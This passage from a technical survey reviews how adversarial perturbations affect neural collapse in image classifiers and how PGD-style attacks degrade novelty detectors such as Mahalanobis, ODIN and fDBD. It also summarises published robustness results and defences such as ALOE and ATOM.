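Su and colleagues tested the link between collapse and robustness directly. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 400 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, long enough to reach the late phase in which collapse occurs. They then perturbed the training images with PGD and measured the neural-collapse properties again on the perturbed features. The perturbation budget was 8/255, with ten steps for the CIFAR datasets and five for the larger ImageNette images.

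The control experiment added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every colour value. This noise has about the same Euclidean length as the largest perturbation the attack could make, so any difference in outcome comes from the direction of the change, not its size.

The noise hardly affected the simplex, but when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the features no longer clustered and their means no longer formed a simplex. They also tested smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and the damage grew steadily with the budget.

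Part of the structure came back when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the class the network now predicted. The mean feature of the images misread as, say, trucks pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the real trucks. The angular error was 11.4 degrees, compared with 96.4 degrees between clean class means. The new means were uneven in length, however. Su and colleagues call this movement from one cluster to another "cluster leaping". It was not guaranteed, because the attack only pushed each image away from its true class, without specifying a target class.

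The untargeted attack filled some predicted classes with many images and left others nearly empty, which makes a simplex hard to recognise. So they also ran a targeted attack, moving images of class 1 to class 2, class 2 to class 3, and so on, with the last class going to the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the perturbed classes were again at equal angles and pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean means, but their lengths varied on CIFAR-10 and the features around them were more spread out than clean ones.

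The small angles that Su and colleagues report are between averages, and an average can point in the right direction while many of the individual features do not. Their summary, that perturbed images end up almost exactly at the target class mean, is therefore too strong for a reader interested in detectors. Even an image only 11.4 degrees from the target direction has a cosine of 0.98 with it, which would fail the limit of 0.99 in the three-class example. A real detector may need a looser limit, since familiar test images also scatter. Su and colleagues did not run a detector in this experiment, so their results do not show how many of the perturbed images would have passed one.

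### Robustness without collapse

Adversarial training replaces the training images with perturbed versions, which the attack recomputes as the network changes. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until they correctly classified all the training images, both clean and perturbed. The clean and perturbed features then each formed a simplex, and the class means of the two simplices pointed in the same directions. The perturbed features were still more spread out than the clean ones. Because the means agreed, assigning each image to the nearest class mean also worked on perturbed training images.

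The agreement did not carry over to new images. On the test sets, the adversarially trained networks classified fewer than 40% of the attacked images correctly, and the attacked features did not form a simplex. The simplices therefore matched mostly on images that the networks had already learned to handle.

Su and colleagues also tried TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Writing f(x) for the class probabilities and x̃ for the perturbed image, its loss is

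(softmax loss of f(x) on the true class) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̃)), with β = 6.

The second term measures how much the perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. Training drove both terms to zero, but the features did not form a simplex, and their relative scatter was about ten times that of the adversarially trained networks. TRADES therefore produces robustness without collapse, even though ordinary training collapses the features and leaves the network vulnerable to attack.

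*3D-ANC* (2025) aims to make the recognition of three-dimensional shapes more robust by spacing class centres at equal angles. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) instead assigns each class its own block of features and penalises the network for activity outside the correct class's block. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features. The classes then occupy directions at right angles to each other, and the features of one class can still vary inside its block.

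Samanta and colleagues prove that no disturbance δ can change the prediction from class y if

‖δ‖ < ⟨w_y, h⟩ / ‖w_y − w_k‖ for every other class k.

The proof assumes perfectly separated blocks and adds δ to the feature vector h, so it has the same gap as the earlier arguments. In experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, the method was more accurate than ordinary training under Gaussian noise and a single-step gradient attack, but only about as accurate under PGD with 20 steps. Samanta and colleagues conclude that their geometry does not change the network's local behaviour enough to resist an attack that keeps recomputing the gradient.

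Su and colleagues found that ordinary collapsed networks, too, resist random noise but not PGD. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses collapse to guide training, draws the same lesson from their work and treats robustness as separate from the compactness of clean features.

### From the feature map to the detector

These experiments used familiar images and attacks on the classifier. They bear on novelty detection through a short argument:

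1. The detection score depends on the image only through its features, so s(x) = g(h(x)) for some function g.
2. For an unfamiliar image x, some perturbation δ within the budget moves h(x + δ) into a class cluster.
3. The detector accepts any feature vector inside a class cluster.

The detector therefore accepts x + δ whether the formula g is a distance, an angle or a residual, so in this sense a geometric detector is no more robust than its feature map.

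Let R(x) be the set of feature vectors that the attacker can reach from x within the budget, and let A be the set that the detector accepts. An outlier attack on x can succeed exactly when R(x) and A overlap. The defender chooses A, but for the detector to pass 95% of familiar images, A must contain their features. So if more than 5% of familiar images have features inside R(x), the two sets must overlap, and no choice of g can protect x.

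Collapse can help either side. Tighter clusters let the defender shrink A, the region of feature space that the detector accepts, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach. But they also pack the familiar features into a few small regions that the defender can't exclude without rejecting many familiar images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the attacker can reach every point within 0.05 of μ_1, the mean feature of class 1. If the features of class 1 are typically 0.5 from their mean, hardly any of them lie that close, and a detector could reject the whole region while rejecting few familiar images. If they all lie within 0.05 of μ_1, the region contains 10% of all familiar images, and every detector that accepts 95% of familiar images must accept part of it.

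Collapse also helps the attacker choose a direction to aim in. Under NC3, the last-layer weight vector w_k points along μ_k − μ_G, so an attacker who has the network but none of its training data can read each cluster's direction from the weights.

Tight clusters may even make the features change faster between classes. When a picture of class 1 gradually blends into a picture of class 2, the features must travel a total of 1.73 from one class mean to the other. If they stay close to one mean or the other for nine tenths of the blend, they must cover nearly the whole distance in the remaining tenth, moving at about ten times their average speed. This doesn't establish whether such a steep region lies near a particular mailbox picture.

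### Where the argument can fail

A detector that also uses features from earlier layers does not satisfy the first premise as written. Su and colleagues found some reason to use those layers. When they attacked ordinary networks, the early-layer features of the attacked images stayed about as clustered as those of clean images. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class centre in an early layer gave the correct class about 40% of the time, on both training and test data, although the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to almost zero.

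A detector could use this by comparing the early layers with the final prediction. But nothing in the attack that left the early layers intact required changing them. The argument also covers a detector that uses several layers if we replace h(x) with the features of all those layers joined into one vector. The attacker then has to find an input whose combined features the detector accepts. This is harder, but Kaya and colleagues' attack on whole batches did it for familiar images. A mailbox also has no correct road-sign class for the early layers to preserve, so we cannot tell from the 40% figure whether those layers would expose it.

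The second premise, that an unfamiliar image cannot reach a cluster, depends on the image, network and budget, so only an experiment can establish it. The jumps between clusters that Su and colleagues observed started from familiar images, and it's not obvious whether unfamiliar ones are easier or harder to move. In the three-class example, the mailbox starts 0.81 from μ_1, while an image at μ_2 starts 1.73 away. But training has made the network respond strongly to the differences between classes 1 and 2, and it may respond much less to small changes in an image unlike any in its training data.

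When Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN, perturbed noise images almost never got past the detector on one network but nearly always did on another. A large difference between an unfamiliar image and the training data can therefore sometimes defeat an attack, but it does not guarantee safety.

Adversarial training targets the second premise by making h(x) change less within the perturbation budget. It does not remove the problem. In Su and colleagues' networks, a perturbation of at most 8/255 was still enough to produce a wrong prediction for more than 60% of the attacked test images. The share that would pass a strict detector may be lower, because a wrong prediction does not have to land deep inside a cluster.

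A feature map that is harder to attack may also separate familiar from unfamiliar images less well when nobody is attacking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways, by testing 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images without any attack. Among the versions less accurate than the standard network (76.2%), most of which had gone through adversarial training, detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Detectors based on softmax confidence worsened most, while the nearest-neighbour score and fDBD were less sensitive.

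The third premise fails if "inside a cluster" only means close enough to change the predicted class. Su and colleagues measured uneven feature lengths and extra scatter in attacked images. A detector that checks the feature norm or uses a strict distance limit might therefore detect them.

These traces probably come in part from the goal of the attack. An attack on the softmax loss has no reason to stop at the class mean. Take the three-class example with w_k = μ_k, and put the features at a·μ_1. The softmax probability of class 1 is

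1 / (1 + 2e^(−1.5a)),

which is 69% at the class mean, where a = 1. It rises to 91% at a = 2 and 99.5% at a = 4, so the attack keeps gaining by making the features longer. Feature matching minimises the distance to μ_1 instead, and gains nothing by going past a = 1. A detector that catches the overshoot has caught one kind of attack, and it still has to accept features that match those of an ordinary familiar image.

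### Detection and classification are almost equally hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked image correctly. Defenders who look for traces of an attack hope to benefit from this difference. He considers a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image x of class y if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either outputs y or rejects.

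From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the detector is robust on a stop sign at a budget of 8/255, and the attacker changes the sign by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

- If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier gives the detector's answer, which must be "stop sign".
- If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that one.

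The search always finds an accepted image, because the original stop sign is within 4/255 of the input and the detector accepts it. The search can't return a wrong label, because every image it examines is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original, and the detector never accepts an image under the wrong label within that distance. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

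This classifier would have to search too many images for anyone to run it. Each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image can change by up to four levels in either direction, which gives nine options per value and about 10^2931 images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a classifier far better than any known one, the claim is probably wrong.

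The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust at ε, but it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. He converted each detector's results into the share of images on which it would be robust, then compared that share with the best robust classifiers of the time at half the perturbation size. The results claimed for 12 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best known. The table shows four detectors that use features or class scores. Perturbation sizes written as fractions of 255 limit the change to each colour value, and the others limit the length of the whole perturbation.

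| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation size | Claimed robustness | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Class scores under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

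Tramèr treats many of these claims as worst-case results, although they rest on fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. Roth and colleagues make a modest claim for their detector (last row), and it passes the test even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The test can therefore give reason to suspect a detector that fails it, but it provides no evidence that a detector works.

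Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. One classifier was guaranteed to classify 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector had a guarantee for 37% at 8/255. At twice those perturbation limits, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

The theorem does not settle how hard novelty detection is. Its definition of robustness covers only images that have a correct class, so a detector could satisfy it and still accept every perturbed image of a mailbox. The proof also fails for a mailbox, because its search requires the detector to accept the original image, which a novelty detector should reject. Under the theorem's definition, rejecting a slightly altered stop sign is a success, but in novelty detection it means an inlier attack has succeeded.

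A detector that must withstand both inlier and outlier attacks is a two-class classifier, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as its classes, and the robust error that Chen and colleagues defined is that classifier's error under attack. It must therefore be correct at the full distance ε, without the factor of two that rejection provides in Tramèr's setting. Two classes may be easier to separate than ten, but the "unfamiliar" class contains every image outside the training classes, and no training set can represent all of them.

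## How much detection is lost when the score is attacked

An attack budget of 1/255, the smallest that a digital image allows, is often enough to make an undefended detector go from ranking familiar and unfamiliar images well to ranking them worse than guessing would.

### Both kinds of image attacked

In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured the loss in detection on a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network. They attacked the detector by perturbing both familiar and unfamiliar images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. For scores based on the softmax, the attack spread the class probabilities of familiar images as evenly as possible and concentrated those of unfamiliar images on as few classes as possible. For the Mahalanobis detector, it targeted the combined score from several layers. The table gives averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

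| Familiar data | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | FPR95, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Largest softmax probability | 98.5% | 73.3% | 97.6% |
| Traffic signs | ODIN | 98.8% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 98.3% | 70.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest softmax probability | 91.6% | 10.3% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.9% | 28.5% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 88.5% | 32.5% | 89.8% |
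| CIFAR-100 | Largest softmax probability | 71.9% | 2.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 83.6% | 21.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 70.9% | 17.9% | 95.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every AUROC under attack was well below 50%, so the perturbed unfamiliar images usually scored as more familiar than the perturbed familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance held up best on CIFAR-10, but only at this budget. Its AUROC was 5.9% at 2/255 and 1.1% at 4/255.

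Even the 32.5% may be too high, because an attack on the complete scores might have done more damage. The attack left out the image adjustment that the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN make before scoring, as well as ODIN's flattening of the softmax. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between detectors mean little.

On the traffic-sign data, the Mahalanobis detector still ranked 70.5% of the pairs correctly, but it accepted every unfamiliar image at the FPR95 threshold. This can happen because that threshold has to accept 95% of the perturbed signs. Suppose the attack lowers the scores of 30 out of 100 signs below those of all the unfamiliar images and leaves the other 70 above them. The AUROC is then 70%, but a threshold low enough to accept 95 signs also accepts every unfamiliar image. In practice, a defender would set the threshold beforehand on clean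 images, and the attack would cause some mixture of rejected signs and accepted unfamiliar images.

Detection losses tended to be larger when the underlying network was less robust. In a separate attack on the class prediction, also at 1/255, the traffic-sign network classified 88.5% of signs correctly, while accuracy fell to 25.4% on CIFAR-10 and 7.3% on CIFAR-100. This fits the argument that a geometric detector is no more robust than its feature map. But the traffic-sign classifier stayed mostly accurate at a budget that badly damaged its detectors.

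The size of the loss also depends on which images the attacker perturbs. Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, tested a CLIP classifier on CIFAR-10, treating some of the ten classes as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The detection score was the entropy of the class probabilities, and the attacks made small changes meant to be indistinguishable. The AUROC was 89.9% without an attack, 47.4% when only the familiar images were perturbed, 13.8% when only the unfamiliar images were perturbed, and 2.7% when both were.

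### Large pretrained networks

In 2022, Fort tested a much stronger network, a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. The two datasets contain similar photographs, which makes them hard to tell apart, but without an attack the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 98.0%, above a human benchmark of about 96%.

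Fort perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 images and left the familiar images alone. The attack took up to 30 small steps along the sign of the score's gradient. When the largest change to any colour value reached 1/255, the AUROC had fallen

- from 98.0% to 41.3% for the Mahalanobis distance,
- from 97.1% to 71.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance,
- from 94.3% to 27.5% for the largest softmax probability,
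- from 94.7% to less than 10% for a CLIP detector.

The CLIP detector was the easiest of the four to fool, even though it compared each image with the names of both the familiar and the unfamiliar classes.

PGD could probably reduce detection further than these figures show, because it can keep changing every colour value up to the limit of 1/255. Fort let the perturbation grow freely and recorded the score when its largest entry reached 1/255, at which point many other colour values may have changed by less.

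Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. With the Mahalanobis distance, the two networks had AUROCs of 56.1% and 54.9% under attack, and their average score had 68.7%. With the relative version, the figures were 69.8% and 68.5% for the single networks and 78.6% for the average. The attack followed the averaged score, so the improvement does not rely on the attacker overlooking one of the networks. Even so, the best combination lost 19 points, from 97.7% to 78.6%. (The paper's own table gives this loss as 9.05 points, apparently a misprint.)

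The relative distance had a smaller advantage when the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. The plain version fell from 99.4% to 34.5%, and the relative version from 97.2% to 43.2%. House numbers were easier for an attacker to disguise than CIFAR-10 photographs, even though they look less like CIFAR-100 photographs. Fort treats this as weak evidence that very different images are more vulnerable.

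The size of the image the attacker could alter mattered more than any of these choices. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs. In the main test, the attacker could alter the enlarged image, which has 442,368 colour values instead of 3,072. At the same budget of 1/255, when the attacker could alter only the small original, the AUROC was still 93.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.1% for the relative version. Enlarging an image blends neighbouring pixels, so an attacker with access to the large version can imitate nearly any change to the small one and make many other changes.

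The relative distance lost its advantage in this test, which used only 32 images. Detection can still fail on small images, despite the 93.1%. Chen and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector fell to 32.5% at the same budget, also on 32 × 32 images. However, they used a much smaller network without the same pretraining, and they perturbed the familiar images as well.

### Distance to the decision boundary

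More recently, in 2026, Stoica and colleagues attacked fDBD, the score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. They used 40 steps of PGD on the detection score of a ResNet-18 with no defence, perturbing either the familiar or the unfamiliar images but never both at once. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets and three training runs. It starts at a perturbation size of 2/255 because they give no unattacked figure for plain fDBD.

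| Familiar data | Perturbed images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 54.7% | 32.9% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar | 51.2% | 30.4% | 11.0% |

In the outlier attack on CIFAR-10, the familiar images are clean, so the FPR95 is measured at a threshold that a defender could have chosen. At 2/255, the detector accepted 79% of the perturbed unfamiliar images, and at 4/255 it accepted 96%.

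On CIFAR-10, the outlier attack at 8/255 reduced the AUROC of the largest softmax probability to 3.8%. fDBD did better than the other undefended scores in the comparison, probably because inflating the feature norm does not help against it. But the attacker can still change the feature vector's direction, which is evidently enough for the attack to work.

Stoica and colleagues also combined fDBD with PRO, the 2025 method that uses the lowest score it can find near an image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the AUROC from 35.5% to 54.1% under the inlier attack, but only from 17.9% to 19.6% under the outlier attack. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, it slightly lowered the AUROC under the outlier attack. The attack targeted the plain fDBD score without accounting for PRO's search, so an attack designed for the combination might do more damage.

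### When the attack is aimed at the classifier

Other experiments report much smaller losses, or even excellent detection, at larger budgets. The main difference is what the attacks were trying to achieve.

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors using only familiar images, which were either clean or perturbed to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack at 8/255, the AUROC was 84.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, 82.7% for its relative version, 69.2% for the nearest-neighbour score, 56.8% for ViM and 43.6% for the largest softmax probability.

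The differences were larger for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. The AUROC for detecting PGD images was 99.95% with the Mahalanobis distance and 5.2% with ViM. PGD produces high class scores, which lower ViM's novelty score, whereas the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to small deviations that an attack on the prediction isn't designed to avoid.

The Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing on ImageNet (AUROC 49.2%) against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The near-perfect result therefore depended on the traces that PGD leaves. An attacker who knows that the detector uses this distance can remove them. In Borji's experiment with large perturbations, the evasion worked even against a detector fitted to different data from the one under attack.

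In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, which makes their experiments more similar to those of Chen and colleagues. They tested undefended detectors as well as their own defence, using CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and six unfamiliar datasets. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the AUROC of the undefended Mahalanobis distance from 96.8% to 73.6%, and that of undefended ViM from 93.0% to 60.6%.

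Li and colleagues probably aimed those attacks at the classifier, not the detection score. They never name the score as the target, and they used standard attacks from the TorchAttacks library, which normally target the class prediction. Their results also suggest this, because the Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 73.6% with one step as well as with ten, and ten steps on the score should do considerably more damage than one. If the attacks had targeted the score, 73.6% would be remarkable, since Chen and colleagues measured 1.1% at half the budget.

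An attack on the prediction also has no clear purpose for a mailbox, which belongs to none of the classes. Pushing the mailbox away from the class that the network currently predicts first lowers the network's confidence, which can make the mailbox look less familiar, while an outlier attack needs to make it look more familiar.

The exact figures also warrant some caution because PGD and another attack, FAB, gave almost identical results for several detectors, including 60.6% for ViM. This is odd because FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while PGD uses as much of the allowed change as it can.

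The table compares the Mahalanobis results. The familiar data are CIFAR-10 everywhere except in Fort's experiment, which used CIFAR-100.

| Experiment | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Target of the attack | Budget | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Perturbed | Perturbed | Detection score | 1/255 | 32.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Perturbed | Perturbed | Detection score | 4/255 | 1.1% |
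| Fort | Clean | Perturbed | Detection score | 1/255 | 41.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Perturbed | Perturbed | Class prediction (inferred) | 8/255 | 73.6% |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Clean against perturbed | None | Class prediction | 8/255 | 84.5% |

The two highest figures come from the largest budget, so they can't mean that the detector withstands stronger attacks better. The figures also measure different things. An AUROC of 84.5% in the last row means that clean familiar images usually scored as more familiar than perturbed ones. It doesn't measure how well the detector recognizes unfamiliar objects such as mailboxes. ViM's 56.8% in one study and 60.6% in the other don't confirm each other, because the first compares two groups of familiar images and the second compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

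*TriScore* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it applies both kinds of attack to the same detector. The detector combines a score computed from the class scores with probes of the decision boundary and a check on transformed copies of the image. The experiment counted images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean familiar images. An attack on the classifier alone produced this outcome for 77.0% of images on a ResNet-50, 44.7% on a RegNet, 33.2% on a vision transformer and 16.3% on Swin-T, another transformer.

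The attack's objective was then changed to include the detection score, weighted by λ. At the best λ for each network, the success rates rose to 96.0%, 97.2%, 86.5% and 99.3%. Swin-T, which had looked the safest of the four networks, was the most vulnerable. At least 99% of the perturbed images also got past several standard detectors, including one based on the largest softmax probability, although the attack did not target them.

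With λ = 4, the attack's success rate fell to between 15% and 24%, presumably because it weighted evading the detector so heavily that it often failed to fool the classifier. On the ResNet-50, this made the detector-aware attack look much weaker than the ordinary one. A researcher who tried only this λ could have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust.

### Scores without a direct test

None of these score-directed experiments attacked the feature norm, Liu and Qin's 2023 score, ViM or NECO. There seems to be no published test of this kind for ViM or NECO. Ben Ammar and colleagues evaluated NECO on ordinary benchmarks, and the ViM results from Lorenz and colleagues and from Li and colleagues come from attacks that were, or probably were, aimed at the classifier.

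All four scores would probably fail too, but this is an inference. Each has a usable gradient almost everywhere, so PGD can follow it as easily as it follows fDBD's. The alignment part of the Liu and Qin score is equivalent to fDBD under full collapse, so the fDBD results are the closest available measurement of it. Kaya and colleagues' attack on ReAct also supports the inference, because it defeated the detector without using its score.

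The size of each score's loss is harder to predict from its formula, as the results for the relative Mahalanobis distance showed. NECO might also do better than expected on a network where small pixel changes hardly affect the residual.

### Should a detector reject a perturbed familiar image?

Lorenz and colleagues think a detector should catch a familiar image that fools the classifier, as did Lee and colleagues when they proposed the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) explains the reasoning behind that detector: perturbations typically push an image away from natural data, so a large distance should expose them. Rejecting such images also prevents a car from acting on the wrong label when its classifier reads a perturbed stop sign as a speed limit sign.

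Chen and colleagues want the detector to accept an attacked image from a familiar class as still familiar. Li and colleagues agree, arguing that detectors raise needless alarms when they treat such images as unfamiliar. On this view, an attack succeeds if it gets a real stop sign rejected, whether it targeted the detector or the classifier.

Accepting an attacked image makes sense only if the classifier labels it correctly. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an ordinary network misclassified 74.6% of images under a classifier-directed attack at 1/255, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% of all the images. Even if every flagged image was also misclassified, at least 67% of the images were accepted and mislabelled, so the complete system failed on most of them, although the detector did well by Chen and colleagues' definition.

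The two sides also tested very different perturbations. Lorenz and colleagues used PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and their Mahalanobis detector flagged 52% of the perturbed images at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean ones. A larger perturbation budget can make the features more unusual, although different networks and detector versions may explain part of the difference.

Lorenz and colleagues' definition lies between the two positions. They keep Chen and colleagues' rule that a perturbation does not change whether an image is familiar, but add the condition that the classifier's attention map, a heat map of the regions that influenced its prediction, must differ between the clean and attacked images. A perturbed cat image therefore still counts as familiar data, but the detector should catch it because the classifier now relies on different parts of the image. DeepFool is a problem for this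 condition because it changed the predicted label of many images while hardly changing the map.

The right answer depends on what the system does after a rejection, so more experiments can't settle the disagreement. If the system asks a person to look, rejecting a suspicious stop sign does little harm, but a car that ignores rejected signs drives through the junction. *TriScore*'s measure, which counts images that are both misclassified and accepted, suits the first system but would miss the most dangerous error in the second, a rejected stop sign.

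### Whether adaptive attacks are the right standard

Lorenz and colleagues propose testing new detectors at four levels. The first uses strong standard attacks such as PGD, and the second uses larger datasets and networks. At the third, the detector's designers work out a strategy for countering attacks. The fourth uses adaptive attacks and unfamiliar images perturbed to look familiar. Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector to go through at least the first level, but they do not consider withstanding adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

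Researchers developed most of these detectors for natural novelty, such as an object missing from the training data, and a detector can be useful for that even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Lorenz and colleagues note that attackers eventually get around every defence. Requiring a detector to withstand all attacks would therefore rule out every detector.

Success at the first level does not predict success at the fourth. On Swin-T, the *TriScore* detector did well against the attack on the classifier but failed almost completely when the attack also targeted the score.

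Attacking the score of an undefended detector does not require special sophistication. Fort needed no more than 30 simple gradient steps. Adaptive testing becomes demanding when a detector has a defence that the attack must get around.

The first level measures something useful if attackers know about the classifier but not the detector, or rely on ready-made tools. In the mailbox example, though, the whole purpose of the attack is to get past the detector, and a test that perturbs only familiar images to change their labels does not measure that danger.

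## Training detectors to withstand attack

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist small perturbations. It is harder to apply to a novelty detector, which also has to reject images from outside the training classes. For example, an attacker may perturb an image of a mailbox to fool a detector trained on road signs, but the training set contains no mailboxes. The designer must either find unfamiliar images to train on or train without them, and then decide which images to perturb.

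### Which images to perturb

Chen and colleagues compared the main options in 2020. Their own method, ALOE, perturbs everything. It combines adversarial training with outlier exposure and perturbs the auxiliary outliers too. If F(x)_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, ALOE minimises

E over familiar (x, y) of max_δ [ −log F(x + δ)_y ] + λ · E over auxiliary outliers x of max_δ [ −(1/C) Σ_k log F(x + δ)_k ].

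PGD approximates each maximum over the budget B(x, ε). The first term is ordinary adversarial training. With ten classes, the quantity in the second pair of brackets is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 10%. It rises to 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. So PGD searches near each outlier for an image that makes the network confident, and training then reduces that confidence. λ was 0.5. The outliers came from a large collection of small web images that did not overlap with the test data.

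The table shows the AUROC of the largest softmax probability after different kinds of training. At test time, PGD perturbed both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 1/255.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean familiar | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Clean familiar, clean outliers | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
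| Perturbed familiar | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Perturbed familiar, clean outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| Perturbed familiar, perturbed outliers (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

Training on clean outliers made the detector much better at ordinary novelty detection but hardly any more robust. Most of the robustness came from perturbing the familiar images. Perturbing the outliers as well added another 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. A network trained only on clean outliers can correctly assign low confidence to each of them and still assign high confidence to an image one brightness level away.

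ALOE reduced performance only slightly on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 0.2 points lower than that of ordinary outlier exposure, and its classification accuracy was 93.9%, against 94.1% for ordinary training. The reductions were larger on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell by 4 points and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%.

ALOE's false acceptance rates are less encouraging. Under attack, its FPR95 was 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on CIFAR-100. It came close to solving the problem only on traffic signs, where its FPR95 was 0.7%.

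These results come from attacks aimed at the detector's score, but only from single runs of a ten-step attack at the smallest possible budget. At a budget of 4/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 75.5%.

The same five researchers followed ALOE with ATOM in 2021. ATOM tries to make better use of the auxiliary data through outlier mining, which means selecting informative outliers for training instead of drawing them at random. It was designed to resist perturbed unfamiliar images only. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested what happens when the attacker does not respect that limit. They used 100 steps of PGD on the detection score at 8/255. For ATOM on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was

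- 92.5% without an attack,
- 72.8% when only the unfamiliar images were perturbed,
- 8.9% when only the familiar images were perturbed,
- 8.5% when both were.

The 72.8% is nearly as good as the best defence in the comparison, but an attacker could still get almost any real stop sign rejected. On CIFAR-10, ATOM did badly on both perturbed unfamiliar images (44.7%) and perturbed familiar ones (15.6%).

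### A discriminator on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also retrained several other defences at 8/255 and attacked their detection scores with ten steps of PGD. ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3% without an attack to 28.7% when both familiar and novel images were perturbed. The version trained with clean outliers reached 28.5% under the same attack, so perturbing the outliers during training barely helped at this budget. A network adversarially trained only on familiar images scored slightly higher, at 32.5%. It used HAT, a method that sacrifices less accuracy than usual adversarial training.

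They argue that ALOE works only when the auxiliary images represent the unfamiliar images the detector will receive well enough. Their auxiliary images were photographs of food, which may poorly represent handwritten digits or street scenes.

Another of the defences, OSAD, learns to reconstruct clean images from perturbed ones. Its designers had attacked only the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed familiar CIFAR-10 images to attack either the classifier or the detection score, and found that each attack mostly damaged its own target. OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3% and its classification accuracy 41.9% under the attack on the classifier. Under the attack on the detection score, AUROC was 54.4% and accuracy 77.7%.

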